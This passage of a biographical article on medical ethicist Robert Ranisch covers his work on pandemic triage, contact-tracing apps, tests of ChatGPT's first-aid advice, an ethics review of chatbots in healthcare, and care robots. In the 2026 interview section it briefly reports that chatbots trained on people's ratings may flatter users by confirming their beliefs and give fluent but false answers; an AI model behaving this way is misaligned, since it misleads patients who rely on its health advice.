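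Ehni and colleagues examined two decisions: choosing among patients before treatment and ending treatment already begun. They concluded that the recommendations did not consistently apply the goal of saving the most lives. Patient A's case shows how easily this can happen, since doctors may be willing to select patients by prognosis before treatment but unwilling to disconnect a patient whose prognosis is poor.

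A country can remove the inconsistency by applying the goal more strictly, or by admitting that it has other goals too. Germany's parliament later took the second course. As *Simulation of mortality after different ex-ante and ex-post-triage methods* explains, the law it passed allowed doctors to choose between patients before treatment but not to reassign intensive care that a patient was already receiving. This restriction may lead to more deaths. In the simulations of *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used real patient records, a policy of ending treatment according to a severity score cut mortality in intensive care by up to 18 percentage points. But the simulations compare mortality, and can't show how patients' trust would change if they knew that a doctor might give their ventilator to somebody else.

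German intensive care units never had to make these choices in the way Ranisch and his colleagues had feared, but he still thought it had been right to prepare.

### Contact-tracing apps

The preparations also covered smartphone apps that warn users after they have been near an infected person. France chose a centralised system, in which a database collects the contacts and health authorities can follow the chain of infection. Germany chose a decentralised one, in which phones exchange encrypted codes and warn their owners, but the authorities can't see the chain.

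Ranisch, Nijsingh and colleagues (2020), in *Digital contact tracing and exposure notification*, a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, did not ask whether such apps are acceptable in general. They asked which app a government may use, and under what conditions. They proposed seven values for judging the effects of an app, each with a set of questions:

| Value | Example of a question |
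|---|---|
| Public health benefit | Will enough people use the app for it to work? |
| Harm minimisation | Are vulnerable groups safe from stigma and other harm? |
| Privacy | Will the operator delete the data after a fixed time? |
| Justice | Can people with little digital experience use it? |
| Liberty | Can people refuse it and still enter workplaces and public spaces? |
| Solidarity | Will others blame those who don't use it? |
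| Stewardship | Are there safeguards against later use for other purposes? |

Eight further values concern how officials make decisions. Officials should be transparent, keep the burdens in proportion to the threat, earn trust, rely on sound science, make clear who is accountable, act consistently with other measures, involve the public, and be ready to change course if the app fails.

The authors admit that no app was likely to satisfy every demand. Some of the demands also conflict. Bluetooth gives only a rough estimate of the distance between two phones, so it can miss real contacts and report false ones. More precise tracking could be more effective but would reveal more about users. In South Korea, the published information was so detailed that people could identify individual patients. The paper doesn't rank the values, so it would give a minister questions to ask about centralised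 and decentralised apps but wouldn't always settle which to choose.

Ranisch and colleagues are firmer about compulsion. They warn that forcing people to install the app would restrict liberty, could destroy trust and would encourage cheating. They prefer voluntary use, and accept campaigns and some incentives provided that the app doesn't become compulsory in practice. Low uptake might tempt a government to use force. A British study had estimated that around 80 per cent of smartphone users would need an app for it to stop the pandemic by itself. In Germany, downloads had reached about 20 per cent of the population by early August 2020, and Iceland, with the highest rate, had reached almost 40 per cent. An app registers a meeting only if both people have it, so if people meet at random, 20 per cent uptake covers only 4 per cent of meetings (0.2 × 0.2), and 40 per cent covers 16.

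Voluntary use depends on trust, which leads to what they call a pragmatic dilemma. People will install the app if they believe it works, but it works only if enough people install it, so widespread doubt could make it fail. The authors recommend being honest about what the app can and can't do, and having a single app with one clear purpose. They also hold that a government should have good reason to expect a benefit before it introduces an app on a large scale. This is hard to establish for an app that depends on mass use, which may be why they want governments to evaluate the app while people are using it and to keep every measure reversible.

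By the second wave in autumn 2020, Ranisch and his colleagues in the field had guidelines ready for distributing vaccines and for contact tracing that respected privacy, but months passed before anyone used them. "That's frustrating because several developments didn't come as a complete surprise," he said. His complaint is fair about the general reluctance to plan, but contact tracing is a weak example, because Germany had already introduced a decentralised app by the summer, before the contact-tracing paper came out in October. He also suggested that parliaments might need ombudspersons to monitor the long-term effects of their decisions, since politicians make decisions within one term that have effects far beyond it.

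### The appointment at Potsdam

Ranisch took up his tenure-track junior professorship in medical ethics in spring 2021, during Germany's third lockdown. The post belongs to the Faculty of Health Sciences Brandenburg, founded jointly in 2018 by the University of Potsdam, the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus and Senftenberg, and the Brandenburg Medical School Theodor Fontane. They wanted it to develop new kinds of care and new degree programmes, and to improve medical care in the state of Brandenburg. The faculty was still being set up when Ranisch arrived, and he was its first newly appointed professor.

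The founding dean, Cornelius Frömmel, said that Ranisch would concentrate on the ethics of digital health care. Frömmel saw both opportunities and risks in the field, and wanted neither "unreflective euphoria about technology" nor a "fear-driven attack" on what computers make possible. As an example, Ranisch said that the health data phones and smartwatches collect could be very valuable, but that constant tracking may change both how people see themselves and how they relate to doctors and nurses.

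He wanted to work on these questions in research and teaching, offer courses to students outside the health sciences, and keep advising on cases. He proposed a network for ethics consultation in Brandenburg that would serve hospitals and above all outpatient care, where there is usually no ethics committee. His professorship later launched the state's first remote ethics consultation.

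## Digital medicine, chatbots and robots at Potsdam, 2021 to 2026

Symptom checkers were already available when Ranisch arrived at Potsdam. These apps ask users about their complaints and advise whether to see a doctor. He studied them with a group that included Ehni and Wiesing, his co-authors on triage. According to AEM's *AG Digitalisierung und Gesundheit Newsletter Nr. 03* (2025), from a working group of German medical ethicists, the results included a survey on the apps in Germany and interviews with users and general practitioners.

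Many symptom checkers follow a simple decision tree. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, answers questions on almost any subject because it runs on a large language model. This kind of AI system learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and builds its answers piece by piece from those predictions. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more useful as a chatbot but also rewards answers that people like to hear.

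### Asking ChatGPT for first aid

Ranisch expected that practically everyone would soon have a chatbot on their phone, and that some people would ask it for help in an emergency. He joined a team with five emergency doctors to find out what would happen if they did. The team published the results as *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?* in the *Journal of Medical Systems* (Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues, 2023).

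The doctors wrote 22 short cases. Twenty described emergencies in children, taken from the scenarios of an American Heart Association course, and two described adults in cardiac arrest. The children's cases were worded like messages from a frightened parent and ended with "What is the diagnosis?" and "What can I do?" Between 29 March and 10 April 2023, the team entered each case three times into the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and three times into GPT-4, producing 132 answers. The team had set a standard of 95 per cent, which for each case meant six good answers out of six.

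| What the answer contained | Answers, out of 132 | Cases where all six answers passed, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 124 (94%) | 19 |
| Advice to call emergency services | 94 (71%) | 12 |
| Correct first aid advice | 83 (63%) | 10 |

The abstract gives nine cases for first aid, but the results section gives ten, and only ten fits the abstract's figure of 45 per cent.

A parent asks once, so the middle column better reflects a family's risk. The last column shows how much the result depended on luck. Both models were much better at diagnosis than at advising what to do. In one case, a five-month-old baby had vomited all day and was too weak to drink. All six answers had the diagnosis right and recommended medical help, but none recommended calling an ambulance, which the doctors considered necessary. For a two-year-old choking on a Lego brick, all the answers again had the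 diagnosis right, but they recommended treatment meant for infants, and only one mentioned the Heimlich manoeuvre. GPT-4's answers usually included a warning that it could not replace professional help, but GPT-3.5's rarely did.

Bushuven and colleagues advised against relying on either model, but thought the models might do better than people in certain emergencies. They pointed to studies in which emergency call operators, triage nurses and general practitioners also fell short of 95 per cent, sometimes below 60. The comparison is loose, because those people dealt with different cases and nobody was tested on these 22.

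OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures from early 2023 are no guide to a chatbot of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies* later tested the newer models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found that their advice was still patchy. The researchers used two devices to ask both models 13 questions from American guidelines on resuscitating children. Of the 52 answers, five were complete and three agreed fully with the guidelines. This test was harder than the one in 2023, because an answer can help a parent and still leave out a detail. The scores therefore don't show that the models had got worse.

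### What ethicists made of it

Ranisch and his Potsdam colleague Joschka Haltaufderheide also reviewed what others had written about the ethics of these models. They searched databases in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, and found 796 results, of which 53 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant texts. In *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare*, a systematic review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024) sorted the 53 texts into four fields: clinical work, support for patients, support for health professionals and researchers, and public health.

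The 53 texts expressed a lot of hope, but hardly anyone had used the models in real clinical work. Writers expected the models to sort patients in crowded emergency departments, translate medical jargon, draft discharge summaries, and bring some mental health support to countries with few specialists. Only 23 of the texts were original articles, and 11 were letters to journals. More than two thirds came from North America and Europe, and the reviewers noted a lack of critical voices from elsewhere on whether the technology would help poorer countries.

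Most of the worries were familiar from earlier debates about AI. A model can treat groups of patients unequally because of its training data, doctors may be unable to explain its output, and patients' data may end up with a company. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch thought the distinctive concern was that these models produce false statements that sound convincing. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, published later, found that bias and fairness was the most common main topic, with seven of 27 papers, compared with two for misinformation. The two results are compatible, because a new problem need not be the most discussed. The later review also counted safety and reliability separately, and false answers are partly a reliability problem.

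Nearly everyone wanted human oversight. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch agreed, but replied that the difficult part is deciding what counts as enough oversight in a given setting. This depends on who is using the model, how much that person knows, how much harm an error could do and what the alternative is. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a conversation from that morning can check it against her own memory, while the parents of the choking child have no time and nothing to check the answer against.

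Oversight can also be unfair to the person doing it. Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to approve several hundred AI findings a day. If she misses an error, she is formally responsible, although nobody could have checked all the findings properly. Ranisch discussed this problem in "Scapegoat-in-the-Loop?", a 2024 commentary in *The American Journal of Bioethics* whose title plays on the engineers' phrase "human in the loop".

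The review ends with an idea from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who calls the introduction of a technology a "social experiment" when its benefits and risks become clear only after many people are using it. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch used the term descriptively, but they also concluded from it that hospitals and developers should introduce the models gradually and learn from each step. They bluntly criticized their own field too, where some researchers seemed driven more by curiosity than by method and had tried ChatGPT on real patients' data.

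### The 2026 interview

By July 2026, surveys suggested that almost half of Germans had asked a chatbot about their health. Ranisch told the University of Potsdam that many studies had shown that chatbots assess symptoms well under ideal conditions, but that it was "a completely different matter when users actually turn to the chatbot".

Some of the best evidence for this is in his own 2023 study. Croup, a swelling of the upper airway, gives small children a cough like a dog's bark. When the case mentioned barking, all six answers named croup. The team then removed that clue, because a parent might not think to mention it, and the models identified croup only half the time. A doctor would also find croup harder to recognise without the bark, but could ask what the cough sounds like. Haltaufderheide and Ranisch had noted that most models of that period did not ask such questions. Ranisch also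 suspected that the textbook cases might have been in the models' training data, and that the good results came from simply recalling the answers. The team reworded the standard scenarios for that reason, though rewording can't rule out recall.

Some of the evidence against him concerns how laypeople judge chatbot answers. The review *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* describes a 2024 study by Scquizzato in which 14 professionals and 16 laypeople assessed ChatGPT's answers to 40 questions about cardiac arrest. The laypeople rated the answers good or excellent. This is weak evidence because the answers on resuscitation itself scored lower and laypeople are poorly equipped to notice a medical error.

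A better objection is that people without a chatbot often have no help. Bushuven and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT outperformed people without medical training. If that is right, a parent who describes the case badly and gets a mediocre answer may still decide better than a parent with nobody to ask. Ranisch's claim is a good reply to anyone who infers from exam results that chatbots are safe for the public, but it doesn't show that people are worse off for using them. The first-aid tests also used questions that researchers had written, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a panicking parent types the question.

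His second concern was that users can't tell a good answer from a bad one. "AI models have no sense of truth," he said. Since training rewards answers that please people, a chatbot may confirm what its user already believes, and its answers are fluent whether or not they are correct. A chatbot might advise a stroke patient to rest, he said, and similar things had already happened. He was surprised by how much persuasive but dangerous nonsense one of his team's studies found. But he also saw fluency as a strength, because many people find chatbots easier to understand and more empathetic than doctors.

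Ranisch wanted chatbots to complement doctors and suggested several uses. A model could turn a ward-round conversation into a note for the patient's file and a version the patient can understand. Doctors might prescribe an avatar for use at home, which would ask daily about sleep, food, fever and medication. Chatbots could help people waiting for psychotherapy, although the chatbots have no duty of confidentiality and only simulate a therapeutic relationship. He called it ethically necessary to free up staff time. The avatar fits awkwardly with his earlier worry about constant tracking, and in the interview he didn't say how a doctor should weigh its usefulness against that worry.

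He was more reserved about predicting disease. A German-Danish group had trained a model called Delphi-2M on British health records, tested it on Danish ones and found that it could estimate the risk of hundreds of diseases. Ranisch thought the model was interesting for research on whole populations but found its name exaggerated, because it is not an oracle for individuals.

By then OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were offering health versions of their chatbots in the United States, ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, and were addressing patients directly. Ranisch said that use on this scale "resembles a huge real-world experiment" with an unknown outcome. This claim goes further than the review. Van de Poel's social experiment could be responsible if people introduced the technology in small steps and stopped when something went wrong. Both are hard to do when a product reaches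 millions of people within months, and most of its users do not think they are taking part in an experiment.

In 2026 Ranisch also co-wrote "Mind the trap", a three-page article on conversational AI in *The American Journal of Bioethics*, with Frank Ursin, Wolf-Tilo Balke, Tanja Henking and Sabine Salloch. It deals with the humanisation of chatbots and with "techno-moral change", the way a new technology alters the moral standards people use to judge it. Hannover Medical School's *Recent Publications* lists it together with "Digital bioethics: exploring an emerging field", which came out online in April 2026. The entry for the second paper names only its first three authors, so Ranisch's part in it is unclear from the list. According to ZB MED's *Digital Bioethics Network*, digital bioethics uses computing and data science to study ethical questions, for instance by analysing social media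 posts or large numbers of ethics case reports.

### Robots in elderly care

From 2022 to 2025 Ranisch led E-cARE, a project to write ethical guidelines on robots in elderly care for the Federal Ministry of Health, which funded it. It focused mainly on social robots, which keep people company, play or talk with them, and often look like animals or humans. Some critics consider these robots a threat to good care because they are meant to satisfy a need for closeness that only people have met until now. Supporters reply that they can improve their users' lives.

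Specialists had argued about this for decades, but Ranisch and his team wanted to hear from people who might one day need the care, so they organised a citizens' conference over three weekends between April and June 2024. The city supplied 3,500 random addresses, and 62 people replied. The team drew 25 of them by lot, taking account of age, gender and experience of care. BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Citizens' Council on robotics in geriatric care* credits all 25 with the final declaration, but four had dropped out and 21 signed it. Because so few people replied, the group probably cared more about the subject than Potsdam residents as a whole.

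The participants imagined elderly care in 2050, questioned 11 experts and then wrote the University of Potsdam's *Erklärung Potsdamer Bürgerinnen und Bürger zur Robotik in der Altenpflege* (2024) ("Declaration by Potsdam citizens on robotics in elderly care"). The organisers proposed the experts. The citizens voted on the proposal and also asked for a health economist, whom the team then found. Ranisch was one of the experts, and the declaration refers to his evidence on liability. That gave him more influence than a neutral host would have had, although the organisers state that the citizens wrote and adopted the text themselves.

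The declaration starts with a forecast that Germany could be short of up to 690,000 professional carers in 2049. Its 20 demands allow robots only where both the carer and the person receiving care demonstrably benefit, and never as a substitute for human care. The citizens hoped that machines would carry the trays so that carers had more time to talk. They also wanted developers to consider private homes. In 2021, relatives alone looked after 51 per cent of people in need of care, and 16 per cent lived in care homes.

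Several demands concern consent. People should be able to state in a living will which uses of robots they accept, such as conversation but not washing. Anyone who refuses must still receive good care. The group could not agree on people who have left no instructions. Some members wanted robots used only for those who had actively consented, and others for everyone who had not objected.

The citizens also worried about deception. Suppose a woman with dementia mistakes a human-like robot for her nephew. The declaration lets staff use the robot only under supervision. If she had agreed to robots in advance, they may use it as long as a carer judges that it does her no harm. These rules protect her but take up staff time, which the robots were meant to save.

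The demands about evidence show a similar tension. The citizens found the existing studies too short, too close to industry and mostly confined to care homes, and wanted thorough research before any widespread use. Yet they also called it necessary to press ahead with robots and wanted the infrastructure built as quickly as possible. These demands are compatible if the money goes first to things that care needs anyway, such as reliable internet access, but they conflict once a care home has to decide whether to buy a robot now.

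The participants also demanded that health and long-term care insurance pay for robots, so that access doesn't depend on income, and that self-learning machines remain under human control. They handed the declaration to the ministry on 15 July 2024. Ranisch described it as a mandate to politicians, companies and researchers, and his team was to add its own ethical guidelines.

He also worked on surgical robots, which have much less independence than care robots. The surgeon usually steers the instruments from a console. In November 2024, he, Haltaufderheide, Stefanie Pfisterer-Heise and Dawid Pieper released a preprint of a systematic review of the ethics of robot-assisted surgery.

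In 2026, the faculty brought medical technology to the stage with the project "Mensch – Du – Maschine!" ("Human – You – Machine!"), in which residents of Oranienburg, a town north of Berlin, act out the medicine of the future. Horn-Conrad (2026) announced the project that October in *Theater trifft Wissenschaft* ("Theatre meets science").

### Teaching and the federal ethics committee

In the summer of 2024 Ranisch and Haltaufderheide taught future developers at the Hasso Plattner Institute, a centre for computer science in Potsdam. Their course, *Ethics in Digital Health and Technology* (2024), was compulsory in the Digital Health programme. Its sessions covered accountability for medical AI, fairness in large collections of health data, privacy on mobile devices and responsibility for robots. The last two sessions covered the students' own profession and methods for building ethics into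 a design from the start. The institute is a sensible place to teach the subject, because developers can still change a product that a hospital ethicist would see only after the hospital had bought it.

In 2025 State Secretary Thomas Steffen of the Federal Ministry of Health appointed Ranisch to the new national Specialised Ethics Committee for Special Procedures. According to BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg, the committee was to begin work at the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices on 1 July 2025. It examines unusually new or complicated drug trials, including the first trials of a substance in humans and trials of advanced therapies such as gene therapies. First trials in humans raise the translational dilemma that Ranisch had already described for heritable editing.

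Germany created the committee through its Medical Research Act, which is meant to make the country more attractive for drug research. The committee therefore has to protect trial participants and help speed up approval. These aims are compatible as long as the time saved comes from simpler procedures and members who know the field, but they would conflict if a deadline left the committee too little time to question a risky trial.

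Ranisch was still a junior professor in July 2026. If his post runs for the usual six years, the decision on a permanent professorship is probably due around spring 2027.
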